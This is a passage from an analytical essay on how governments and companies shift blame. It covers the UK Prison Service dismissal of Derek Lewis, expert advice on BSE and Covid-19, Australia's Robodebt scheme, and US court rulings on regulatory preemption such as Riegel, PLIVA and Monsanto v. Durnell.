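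Other figures in the dispute were equally hard to interpret. Lewis said he spent an average of an hour a day in meetings with Howard "and others". Howard said his records showed about one meeting a week with Lewis. Both could be true, because Howard counted only the meetings he attended. Straw also said that ministers had called Lewis out of an interview with the Learmont inquiry at least five times. Widdecombe replied that they had delayed the start, caused an early lunch and called him out once, because a minister needed urgent briefing before radio and television interviews.

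Even legitimate questions can weaken an agency's independence if there are enough of them. Alan Beith, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued that prison staff learned to refer everything upwards because they never knew where Howard would intervene next. Briefing ministers also left staff less time for security.

Howard's examples suggest that the boundary moved to suit him. He said that ministers should not decide how much of its capital budget the service spent on items such as sensors. But he defended holding up the appointment of a personnel director because he considered a salary of £100,000 and a 20 per cent bonus excessive. He said such staffing decisions lay outside Lewis's authority. That may have been correct, but it meant Howard could refuse one manager's pay while Lewis took the blame for a missing alarm.

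### Why Howard survived and what it cost him

The agency gave Howard a plausible argument and a senior official to dismiss, but that may not be why he kept his job. John Major, the prime minister, fully supported him, and the Conservatives had enough votes to defeat Labour's motion. Labour also made mistakes. A newspaper had quoted Straw as saying that Howard moved Marriott against Lewis's advice, but Lewis had favoured the move and opposed only a suspension. Howard used such errors to avoid the more precise question of who had chosen the day of the move.

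Howard also controlled most of the evidence. Tony Blair, the Labour leader, asked him to let Drew, Marriott and the civil servants at the meeting testify. Howard said it was "laughable" to think that Drew and Marriott could help, because neither had attended, but he did not let the civil servants who had been there testify.

Lewis was an unusually risky person to blame. Career civil servants generally cannot defend themselves in public, but he had come from business on a contract that ran until September 1996, and dismissing him early gave him a legal claim. As Macintyre and Mills explained, a lawsuit could also give him access to thousands of documents from the Learmont inquiry and get round the Official Secrets Act's restrictions. Howard had proposed an agreed departure at the end of the year. Once he instead dismissed Lewis and publicly cited Learmont's criticisms, Lewis had a reputation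 to defend and less reason to stay quiet.

He also had support on the board. *Home Secretary ignored pleas* (Macintyre, 1995) reports that Sir Duncan Nichol, a board member and former head of the National Health Service, had warned the Home Office that a change at the top would be "severely damaging". Two of the board's four non-executive directors resigned in protest.

The settlement was nearly twice the roughly £115,000 in basic salary left on Lewis's contract. It may have covered lost bonuses or other benefits, but it also spared the Home Office a trial. Including £41,000 for Lewis's legal costs and about £16,000 for the government's own, the public paid about £277,000. The settlement did not resolve the dispute over what Howard had told Parliament, which later did him more harm than the settlement itself.

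### The sequel of 1997

After the Conservatives lost the May 1997 election, Howard stood for the party leadership. Widdecombe had defended him in the 1995 debate, but now said she regretted not resigning over Lewis's dismissal. She campaigned publicly to stop Howard from becoming leader.

On 13 May Jeremy Paxman interviewed Howard on the BBC's *Newsnight* and asked whether he had threatened to overrule Lewis. Paxman asked the question 14 times, The Independent reported, and Howard never answered directly. Howard later explained that he had needed to check the papers. Widdecombe pointed out that he had denied the same allegation in the Commons in 1995.

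Six days later she set out her case in Parliament. She accepted that Howard had never formally instructed Lewis to suspend Marriott, but complained that he had pressed for it, taken advice on overruling Lewis, and then given MPs a misleading account of both. Straw, now home secretary, released detailed records of the meetings. Howard denied misleading Parliament and said that he had never gone beyond what he was entitled to do.

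Howard came last of five candidates in the first round of the leadership election. *Howard's 'triple deceit'* (Sengupta and Bevins, 1997) reported a belief that William Hague, the eventual winner, had backed away from an alliance with Howard partly because of what Widdecombe was about to say. Howard might have lost anyway, and he still became party leader in 2003.

Despite having called the division of responsibility artificial, Straw kept the Prison Service as an agency and left the director general to run its operations. But he required ministers, instead of the director general, to answer MPs' written questions about prisons, including those about operations.

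### Was the case typical?

Ministers had made Howard's argument before. *Political Responsibility for UK Prison Security* (1998), an article in the journal *Public Administration*, reviews four serious security failures in England and Northern Ireland since 1983 and finds that ministers' standard response was to blame operational error rather than the government's own policy framework. But the dismissal and the lawsuit were unprecedented.

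Ministers had also used the argument before there was an agency to blame. After a mass escape from the Maze prison in 1983, James Prior, the Northern Ireland secretary, told MPs that he would resign if an inquiry traced the escape to his policy or his failure to act. He stayed in office, and Howard quoted him as a precedent in 1995. Prior's case makes it harder to argue that Howard would have lost his post without the agency, although the two escapes, more than 11 years apart, are too different for a firm comparison.

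It is also unclear whether Howard dismissed Lewis to protect himself or because he had lost confidence in him. Mills reported that Howard had already refused in April 1995 to renew Lewis's original contract, and Widdecombe said that Howard had wanted Lewis out well before the Learmont report. She considered the report a pretext, but a minister who honestly thought an agency head was failing might have acted similarly. Lewis's record is consistent with either motive. By Widdecombe's figures, escapes fell by 77 per cent under his leadership, but the two most damaging ones happened within four months of each other.

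The case is much better evidence of who controlled the decision about Marriott. A framework document gave Lewis that decision, the official minutes attributed it to him, and he had told a committee that it was his. But the private secretary's notes record Howard insisting on the day. Researchers who relied only on the public documents would have concluded that the agency had acted independently.

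A single dispute, especially one that left such good records, cannot show how often this happens. The public learned about "No, no, no" only because Lewis went to court, Widdecombe turned against her former superior, and the government changed 19 months after the dismissal. If Lewis had accepted the offer to leave quietly at the end of the year, the notes would probably have stayed in the Home Office.

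## Inquiry records on expert committees, collective decisions and vague instructions

Official inquiries can obtain the kind of private record that emerged only by luck in the Prison Service dispute. In 2023 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, went to court to avoid giving the UK Covid-19 Inquiry Boris Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages, and lost. Australia's royal commissions can also compel witnesses to testify and departments to hand over papers. Britain's inquiry into BSE (mad cow disease), led by the judge Lord Phillips, had no such powers, but departments cooperated, and its report ran to 16 volumes.

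However, members of an inquiry know how the decision turned out. A warning that looks decisive in their report may have reached a minister as one paragraph among hundreds, so a minister who ignored it was not necessarily avoiding blame.

### What ministers asked scientists about BSE

British vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. It spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. People could catch it from infected beef, and the human form has since killed 178 people in Britain. Until March 1996, ministers insisted that beef was safe. That month they announced a probable link between BSE and the human disease.

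In 1988 the government asked four scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to assess the danger from BSE. None specialised in diseases of this type. They reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Phillips found that ministers and officials kept citing the reassuring half as if it were established science.

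The agriculture ministry also limited what the scientists could examine. According to the New Statesman, Southwood's group worried that contaminated feed might be dangerous to pigs as well as cattle, but the ministry insisted that pigs were outside the group's remit. Officials then repeatedly cited the absence of pigs from the group's report as proof that the scientists saw no risk to pigs.

Ministers may also have influenced the advice without asking for anything. Southwood later said his group had considered a wider ban on cattle offal in human food but thought the ministry would never accept it. If so, ministers were describing the advice as independent when the group had already adjusted it to allow for their reluctance.

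A permanent committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), took over in 1990. Its members had watched a demonstration at a slaughterhouse and believed that workers could easily remove the whole spinal cord, one of the most infectious parts of the animal, so they advised that no further action was necessary. As Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* explains, ministry officials knew that some cord was getting through and took the advice to mean that this contamination didn't matter, so nobody had decided that the actual risk was acceptable.

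David Tyrrell, who chaired SEAC until 1995, told the Phillips inquiry that scientists had come under pressure to declare beef safe and had received "a falsely reassuring picture" of how well the regulations worked, according to Farmers Weekly's *Scientists pressured to proclaim British beef safe* (1998). Farmers Weekly's *Government misled scientists over BSE controls* reports that the committee realised only in 1995 that the controls were failing, because cattle born after the 1988 feed ban were still falling ill.

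Ministers gradually drew SEAC into decisions that were the ministers' responsibility. Phillips wrote that the committee had ended up advising on policy for almost every BSE decision, "contrary to the expectations, and to some extent the wishes, of its members". In March 1996 Douglas Hogg, the agriculture minister, proposed banning meat from all cattle over 30 months old. His colleagues preferred SEAC's recommendation that butchers debone such meat under supervision. The government adopted the ban within two weeks, as shoppers and supermarkets were rejecting beef. The scientists could estimate how much infection deboning would remove, but they had no special knowledge of whether the public would trust the result or how much money farmers should lose.

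### Honest reliance or cover?

Phillips accepted much of the innocent explanation, concluding that the government had not lied because ministers really believed that the risk to people was remote. Their record on offal supports him. Southwood's group had recommended keeping offal out of baby food only, but in June 1989 the government announced a ban on the riskiest cattle offal in all human food. Ministers who wanted the scientists only as cover would have had little reason to go further than the scientists advised.

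In *The politics of expert advice*, Millstone and Van Zwanenberg (2001) argue more harshly that the government used Southwood's group "both deliberately and inadvertently" to give its policy undeserved scientific legitimacy. The confusion over spinal cords looks inadvertent, since officials gained nothing by misunderstanding SEAC. In the case of the pigs, the use of the scientists' silence looks more deliberate, because the officials who cited it worked for the ministry that had imposed it.

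In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood similarly criticised the ministry's secrecy, its soft line with industry and its "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice". He also thought people might never know for certain whether lax enforcement after 1989 had caused any human deaths. That uncertainty protected everyone involved, because nobody could show that a particular death had been avoidable.

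When MPs debated the Phillips report in 2001, one complained that ministers and officials had relied too much on scientific committees for policy advice. The MP also noted that the inquiry had rejected the evidence of two former Cabinet ministers on some points (Hansard, 2001). By then the Conservatives had been out of office for nearly four years.

### "Following the science" on COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, British ministers repeatedly said that they were "following the science". Most of the science came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired with Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer. Whitty told the Covid inquiry that he and his colleagues welcomed the phrase at first, but it soon became "a millstone round our necks".

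SAGE could estimate how far closing schools would slow the virus, but ministers had to decide how many months of schooling were worth giving up to prevent a death. The inquiry found that SAGE's advice was less useful because the government had not set clear objectives. Scientists could not say which measures would be enough if they did not know whether ministers wanted to suppress the virus or only keep hospitals from overflowing.

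A good explanation for the delay in early March is that ministers honestly relied on experts and shared their mistake of waiting. SAGE did not press for much stricter measures until 16 March, a week before the first lockdown. Whitty had warned that people might tire of restrictions if they began too early, but the inquiry found no basis for this idea in behavioural science. The inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

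In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, similarly acknowledged that ministers acted under extreme pressure and that "there was often no right answer or good outcome". She still summed up the response as "too little, too late".

The explanation is weaker for later decisions. On 21 September 2020 SAGE put a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", at the top of a list of measures for the government to consider urgently. Johnson chose local restrictions instead, and a second national lockdown began only on 5 November. He was entitled to weigh jobs and schooling more heavily than SAGE did, but he could no longer say that the scientists had made the choice.

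Ministers also decided which plans the scientists saw. In August 2020 the Treasury, under Rishi Sunak, ran Eat Out to Help Out, which paid half the cost of restaurant meals up to £10 a head. Vallance told the inquiry that he had not known about the scheme until the government announced it. According to the BBC, Whitty called it "eat out to help out the virus", and Vallance thought it "highly likely" to have fuelled deaths. Sunak replied that it had prevented "devastating" job losses and was not responsible for the second wave. This is a real defence of the scheme as an elected minister's economic judgement, but ministers who follow advice only on the questions they choose to ask still control the policy.

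The phrase also exposed the scientists to public anger. Whitty and Vallance stood beside Johnson at televised briefings, and by 2021 strangers were harassing Whitty in the street.

### Cabinet responsibility without a Cabinet decision

In Britain, the Cabinet is the committee of about 20 senior ministers that makes the government's most important decisions. Under the convention of collective responsibility, ministers may argue in private but must defend the result in public or resign, even if they disagreed or were absent. Cabinet minutes usually list the points made without naming the speakers, and remain closed to the public for about 20 years.

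The convention makes the government easier to hold to account because Parliament can treat it as a single body and vote it out, and a minister cannot escape blame by claiming to have opposed the policy all along. But it also hides who argued for what. As in herding, members stay with the group, but here the rules require it, so a minister who fought a decision formally shares the blame equally with the one who proposed it.

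Sharing responsibility in this way is fair only if the members had a real chance to object. The Covid inquiry found that Johnson often sidelined his Cabinet and decided with a few ministers and advisers. On Friday 30 October 2020, he discussed a second lockdown with three ministers: Sunak, Matt Hancock, the health secretary, and Michael Gove, who ran the Cabinet Office. Newspapers reported the plan that night. The full Cabinet held a conference call on Saturday afternoon, and Johnson announced the lockdown a few hours later. A minister who objected could have resigned during a pandemic or defended a plan that newspapers had already reported.

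Bovens thought it was tolerable to hold each member of a small cabinet answerable for the whole, but that assumes the cabinet made the decision. When four people decide and 20 answer for it, the four face less individual blame than they should, and the others answer for something they could not change.

The best excuse for bypassing a Cabinet is that a decision is urgent. In March 2020 infections were doubling every few days, and Cabinet discussions often leaked. But nearly six weeks passed between SAGE's advice on 21 September 2020 and Johnson's announcement on 31 October, enough time for several proper Cabinet debates.

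The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* explains that the inquiry examined all four governments in the United Kingdom so it could compare how they worked. The inquiry found that Scotland's Cabinet often only ratified decisions that Nicola Sturgeon, the first minister, had reached with a smaller group, while the Welsh Cabinet took a full part and usually agreed by consensus. Wales has a smaller government, which makes discussion easier, but it had to respond to the same virus at the same speed.

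Bypassing the Cabinet also makes decisions harder to reconstruct. A secretary takes minutes at a formal meeting, but the only record of an informal group's discussions may be on its members' phones. About 5,000 of Johnson's WhatsApp messages from the first half of 2020 were missing when the inquiry asked for them. Johnson denied deleting them and blamed a technical fault.

The Covid inquiry criticised individuals despite collective responsibility. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that the inquiry found Hancock had given Johnson's office unjustified assurances about his department's ability to cope, and that Sir Chris Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, had failed to correct them. Wormald had become cabinet secretary, the most senior post in the civil service, by the time the report came out in November 2025. Neither Hancock nor Johnson lost office over the decisions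 that the inquiry criticised most heavily. Hancock resigned in 2021 for breaking social-distancing guidance, and Johnson in 2022 after a series of scandals about conduct.

The UK government's formal response concentrated on the inquiry's 19 recommendations and left its other findings to policy teams. This kind of response may help future governments make better decisions, but it does not require anyone to answer for the decisions made in 2020.

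### The law that Robodebt needed

An Australian Cabinet committee formally approved the welfare scheme known as Robodebt, but the officials who wrote the paper for the committee had left out how the scheme worked and why it was probably illegal.

Robodebt was meant to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly figure. The scheme divided that figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The average would be A$500 a fortnight, so the scheme would count A$500 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in all. The government demanded money back unless people could prove otherwise,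 sometimes with payslips more than five years old.

More than A$750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people in this way, according to The New Daily (2023).

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits and wanted to recover more money, developed the scheme with the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law. Officials had doubts from the beginning. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins of DHS objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with legal or outside experts. Jason Ryman, a DHS director, shared the concern but felt he had no time to act on it.

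In November 2014 the Department of Social Services (DSS) obtained legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. The royal commission found no evidence that DSS passed this advice to the Department of Human Services (DHS) at the time. But on 16 January 2015, DHS told Marise Payne, the human services minister, that the law might have to change, and DSS also raised the problem with DHS.

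In February 2015 DHS asked Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, for permission to develop the plan. The document he signed mentioned that DSS thought new legislation was necessary, but by March the papers had dropped this point. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes the royal commission's finding that the proposal for Cabinet, titled "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", disclosed neither averaging nor the legal obstacle, and that these omissions were "apt to mislead Cabinet". The committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

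This was more effective than ordinary vagueness. A minister who tells an agency to balance safety and supply at least reveals that the two may conflict. The ministers on the committee had no reason to ask about averaging, because nothing in the paper suggested the government would use it. If they had known the scheme needed a new law, they would have had to defend averaging in Parliament, where opponents could have worked out the student's case.

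Haste explains part of what happened. DHS first sought Morrison's approval only six weeks before the committee met, and the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio for that year's budget. Staff in one department could easily have assumed that the other had solved the legal problem. Morrison told the royal commission that he had relied on his officials, whose final paper indicated that no legislation was needed. The commission thought he should have asked why the need for legislation had disappeared within weeks, and found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding.

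However, the anti-corruption commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the proposal. Withnell was the DHS manager who had helped draft it.

### Advice that stayed in draft

Haste cannot explain the next four and a half years. By the end of 2016, the press had run many stories about false debts, and critics were asking whether averaging was legal. In January 2017 Mark Gladman, a DHS lawyer, told a colleague that the arguments for it were "weak" and urged the department to consult the government's own solicitors, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023).

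That month the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an inquiry. At a meeting on 16 January, Serena Wilson of DSS did not mention the 2014 advice. DSS had meanwhile obtained new advice in favour of averaging. The royal commission judged that this advice was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The Ombudsman eventually received both pieces of advice, with an explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The instructions given to the lawyers in 2014 would have shown that this explanation was false, but DSS withheld them. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully.

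The department could then cite an independent watchdog's approval against its critics. This was a clearer case of using expert advice as cover than anything in the BSE record. SEAC's members misjudged slaughterhouses partly because officials had not told them enough, whereas the anti-corruption commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

Officials avoided a definite answer in other ways too. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government lost those cases but did not appeal. An appeal could have produced a public ruling that applied to everyone. DHS also hired the consultants PwC to review the scheme, but PwC never formally delivered the report it drafted.

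In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent DSS draft advice that averaging was unlawful. DSS never asked for a final version. Lawyers may send a draft so that the client can correct the facts, and a department may reasonably leave it unfinished if it drops the proposal, but Robodebt was still collecting money every week. While the advice remained a draft, officials could tell themselves, and perhaps a minister, that the department had no settled advice against the scheme.

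The government finally asked the Solicitor-General, its second most senior law officer, who advised in September 2019 that averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November, almost exactly five years after DSS first received similar advice.

### Who answered for Robodebt

Several bodies judged Robodebt afterwards, each with different powers.

| Forum | What happened | Consequence for individuals |
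|---|---|---|
| Federal Court | The government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion in 2020 (mostly refunds and cancelled debts) and agreed to pay another A$475 million in 2025 | None, because taxpayers paid |
| Royal commission, 2023 | Criticised ministers and officials by name and referred some to other bodies | None directly, because it could not punish anyone |
| Public Service Commissioner, 2024 | Found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times | Penalties for some who were still employed, none for those who had left |
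| Anti-corruption commission, 2026 | Found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but none by four others, including Morrison | No referral to prosecutors |

The public service code does not apply to ministers, so the only forum that imposed penalties could not judge them. Kathryn Campbell, who headed DHS when the scheme began, was among the former officials found to have broken the code. She had already resigned from the public service and received no penalty. The anti-corruption commission later cleared her of corruption.

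The commission based its findings of corruption on an intention to mislead, so an official who never asked an obvious question might be careless without being corrupt. This distinction is fair, but it rewards people for staying ignorant. Thompson's test excuses ignorance only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so it would be stricter on a minister who saw a legal warning in February and none in March.

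These findings took nearly three years to reach. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, but reversed that decision after its watchdog criticised how the commissioner had handled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people. A deputy then ran the investigation and questioned more than 40 witnesses in interviews and private hearings.

The commission did not send Withnell's or Wilson's case to prosecutors because the admissible evidence could not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Witnesses had made key admissions during its investigation, but Australian law does not allow prosecutors to use them in a criminal trial.

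## Court rulings and bills: regulatory approval as a shield from liability

Officials can answer their critics by citing a watchdog's approval, as Australian departments did over Robodebt. In the United States, a company can sometimes use a regulator's approval to defeat an injured customer's lawsuit, so that no jury judges what the company did. The effect resembles delegation, because the company can truthfully say that the regulator settled the matter. Seeking approval is not a sign of blame avoidance, however, since the company needs it to sell the product.

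### Express and implied preemption

Americans usually sue over dangerous products under state law. In a failure-to-warn claim, the customer argues that the maker should have listed a danger on the label. Federal agencies regulate many of the same products, and under the US Constitution, federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, including a state claim for damages. This rule is called preemption.

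Preemption is express when a federal statute contains a clause forbidding certain state rules. It is implied when no clause covers the matter but state and federal law still conflict. The plainest conflict is impossibility, where a company cannot obey both laws at once. Courts also find implied preemption when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room.

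The hard cases arise when federal and state law have the same aim but the state demands more. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) gives the example of a federal rule that cuts emissions by 50 per cent and a New York rule that cuts them by 75 per cent. A factory that cuts emissions by 75 per cent obeys both rules, but federal officials may have chosen 50 because they thought a deeper cut would cost too much.

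### Medical devices: Lohr and Riegel

The FDA also regulates medical devices, and a 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In two cases involving the manufacturer Medtronic, the Supreme Court considered whether the FDA's permission to sell a device counts as a federal requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr of Florida sued Medtronic after her pacemaker's wire failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the pacemaker because it was "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market in 1976. Such a review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for a full premarket approval. The Supreme Court let Lohr sue because the FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older one without deciding that its design was safe, so a jury verdict would not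 contradict any specific federal requirement. The Court added that a state may award damages when its rule matches a federal one.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter had gone through full premarket approval, in which the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks and then forbids the maker to change the design or label without permission. The Court ruled eight to one that this approval imposed federal requirements. A jury verdict that the design or label was inadequate would add a state requirement, which the statute forbids, so the claim was barred.

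Under the two rulings, a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits depends on how closely the regulator reviewed the device. That is sensible, but it gives patients different rights based on which type of application the manufacturer filed years earlier. Patients with fully approved devices can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal rule, for example by departing from the approved design, but they must first find the violation.

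### Drugs: Wyeth, PLIVA, Bartlett and Albrecht

The statute on prescription drugs has no similar clause, so drug companies have had to argue implied preemption. The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician named Diana Levine, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. Wyeth argued that it could not have strengthened a label that the FDA had approved. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug add a stronger warning at once and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have obeyed both laws. It would have had a defence only if there were "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the warning.

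A generic manufacturer cannot choose its own warnings, because federal law requires its label to match the brand's. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients had developed a lasting movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug. They argued that the manufacturers could have asked the FDA to change the label for all versions of the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four, reasoning that a company cannot meet a state duty independently if it needs the federal government's special help to do so.

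In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), Karen Bartlett argued instead that the design of a generic painkiller was unreasonably dangerous. The drug had destroyed much of her skin and left her nearly blind, and a jury awarded her $21 million on that claim. The Supreme Court also rejected this claim, by five votes to four, because the manufacturer could change neither the drug's chemistry nor its label. An appeals court had suggested that the company could have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling the drug, but the Supreme Court replied that this would make the impossibility defense meaningless, since a company can always stop selling.

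*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) explained what "clear evidence" means. More than 500 people had broken their thigh bones after taking Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. The FDA had refused a warning that Merck proposed in 2008. The patients argued that the FDA had objected to Merck's wording, which described the injuries as "stress fractures" and made them sound minor. The Court ruled that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told it that it would not approve one. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The test gives companies a reason to disclose what they know, because an FDA refusal does not protect a company that failed to fully inform the agency.

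### Two patients with the same injury

Suppose Ann and Beth both took metoclopramide for four years before 2009, when the FDA ordered a stronger warning about long-term use. Both now have involuntary movements of the face and tongue. Their doctors wrote the same prescription and their bottles had the same label, but Ann's pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug, Reglan, and Beth's supplied the generic.

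Ann, who took the brand-name drug, sues its manufacturer over the inadequate warning label. The company argues that the FDA had approved the label, but this defense fails under *Wyeth* because the company could have added a warning itself and has no letter from the FDA refusing one. The case goes to a jury, which awards her $1 million. Beth, who took the generic, brings the same evidence against its manufacturer, and the judge dismisses her claim under *PLIVA*. If she argues instead that the drug was too dangerous to sell, her claim fails under *Bartlett*. She can sue the brand's manufacturer for writing the inadequate label, but most state courts reject such claims because that company did not sell her the pills. California allows them, and Massachusetts does if the brand's manufacturer was reckless.

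Even the majority in *PLIVA* conceded that the distinction "makes little sense" from the patients' point of view. Beth's position is the usual one, because pharmacists fill about nine in ten American prescriptions with generics, often under state laws that encourage or require it. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers update their own labels, which would have again allowed people like Beth to sue. It withdrew the proposal in 2018.

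The generic manufacturer escapes liability because it had no control over the label. In the extended Zurich game, by contrast, players punished a delegate who had no fair option to choose. The courts' rule seems fairer to the manufacturer, but it leaves Beth with a warning that the manufacturer could not correct. The company that wrote the warning has little financial reason to correct it for her.

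### Roundup and the approved label

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued in Missouri in 2019 because the label had no cancer warning, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. The Environmental Protection Agency first approved the label in 1974, and since 1991 it has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency, however, classifies glyphosate as a probable carcinogen.

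On 25 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) that federal law expressly preempted the claim, so the justices did not have to decide who was right about cancer. The pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and everyone in the case accepted that a duty enforced by a jury counts as a state requirement. The EPA approves a label only after finding that it contains every necessary warning, and the company must then use that label until the EPA approves or orders a change. A jury that demanded a cancer warning was therefore adding a requirement. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, relied heavily on *Riegel*, which reached the same result for devices under a nearly identical clause.

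Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought Missouri had added nothing to the federal requirements. The federal pesticide statute prohibits the sale of "misbranded" products, including those without adequate warnings, and Missouri law also required adequate warnings. In Jackson's view, EPA approval is the agency's opinion that a label meets this standard, and that opinion can be wrong. The statute provides that registering a pesticide with the EPA is no defence to an offence under it. Kavanaugh replied that this provision covers only cases brought by the EPA, and the government told the Court that the EPA does not prosecute companies for using approved labels.

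Jackson pointed out that in 2000 the EPA fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide, another Roundup product whose label the agency had approved in 1999. The EPA had found that the container could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions. Jackson also cited at least six occasions when the EPA had let manufacturers add a state's cancer warning without prior approval, one of them involving a subsidiary of Bayer, Monsanto's parent. These examples weaken the claim that Monsanto had no choice about its label. They matter less to the majority's main argument, which is that a warning the EPA does not require counts as an addition to its requirements even if the company is allowed to include it.

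Before the ruling, Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and The Regulatory Review counted about 69,000 more pending. Plaintiffs can still make other arguments, such as that the product was defective, but failure to warn had been the most successful. Representatives Chellie Pingree and Thomas Massie immediately introduced a bill to reverse the decision, but it had little chance of passing.

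The court's reasoning could protect industries other than pesticides because, as Kavanaugh pointed out, several other statutes contain similar or identical labelling clauses. The Regulatory Review expects little effect beyond pesticides because the case depended on one clause in one statute, and it is right that federal approval does not automatically block lawsuits. For any new statute, the wording of the preemption clause will matter as much as the quality of the regulator's review.

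### Weaker and stronger defences

A company that cannot claim preemption may still use the compliance defence, arguing that it should not be liable, or should be liable for less, because it met the regulator's rules. In most states, compliance is only evidence in the company's favour. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many courts, wrote in 1998 that a jury should consider compliance with safety regulations but may still find the product defective. The usual reason is that regulations set a minimum, which a careful company may need to exceed. Some states give the defence more weight, including Texas, which presumes that a drug company's warnings were adequate if the FDA approved them and requires the patient to overcome that presumption.

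Michigan went furthest, with a 1995 law that protected a company from liability for a drug if the FDA had approved it and it carried the approved label. The law made exceptions for companies that had bribed officials or deliberately withheld information that would have changed the FDA's decision. But in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that patients could use the fraud exception only if the federal government had itself found fraud. Patients injured by a deception that the FDA had missed or chosen not to pursue could not use it. Because of the immunity, the state government also failed in 2011 to recover what it had spent on the painkiller Vioxx. Michigan repealed the law in 2023, effective February 2024.

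The government contractor defence protects companies that build what the government ordered. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter crash off Virginia in which the co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

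The duty to warn is the best feature of this defence. Without it, a contractor would be safer keeping quiet about a flaw, since the government might change the order if it knew. As in *Albrecht*, the company gets protection by telling the official decision-maker what it knows. Michigan's law had a similar exception, but patients could not enforce it.

### When nobody has to pay

Boyle's father could not sue the government instead, because American courts do not allow claims over deaths in military service. If the contractor met the three conditions, neither the company that built the hatch nor the government that approved it would have to pay.

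The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. After a fire on a Brazilian airliner killed more than 120 people in 1973, the airline and the victims' families argued that the American aviation regulator had certified the aircraft carelessly. The Supreme Court rejected their claims in 1984 because the regulator's decision about how thoroughly to inspect aircraft was a policy choice. People can still sue when an agency skips a compulsory step. In 1988 the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that the government had allegedly licensed without receiving the required test data.

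If Durnell sued the EPA for misjudging glyphosate, he would probably lose because he would be challenging a scientific and policy judgement. The majority noted that anyone can petition the EPA to change a label and ask a court to review a refusal. This process makes the EPA give reasons, which is an important part of accountability, and it might protect future users. But it cannot compensate Durnell for his cancer or make Monsanto explain to a jury what it knew and when. Preemption therefore shifts legal responsibility to the EPA, which can be questioned but rarely has to compensate anyone.

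Congress can compensate injured people while still shielding companies from liability. A 1986 law protects makers of childhood vaccines from most lawsuits and pays injured people from a fund supported by a small tax on each dose. People can claim from the fund without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but no jury examines the company's conduct.

### Arguments for and against the shield

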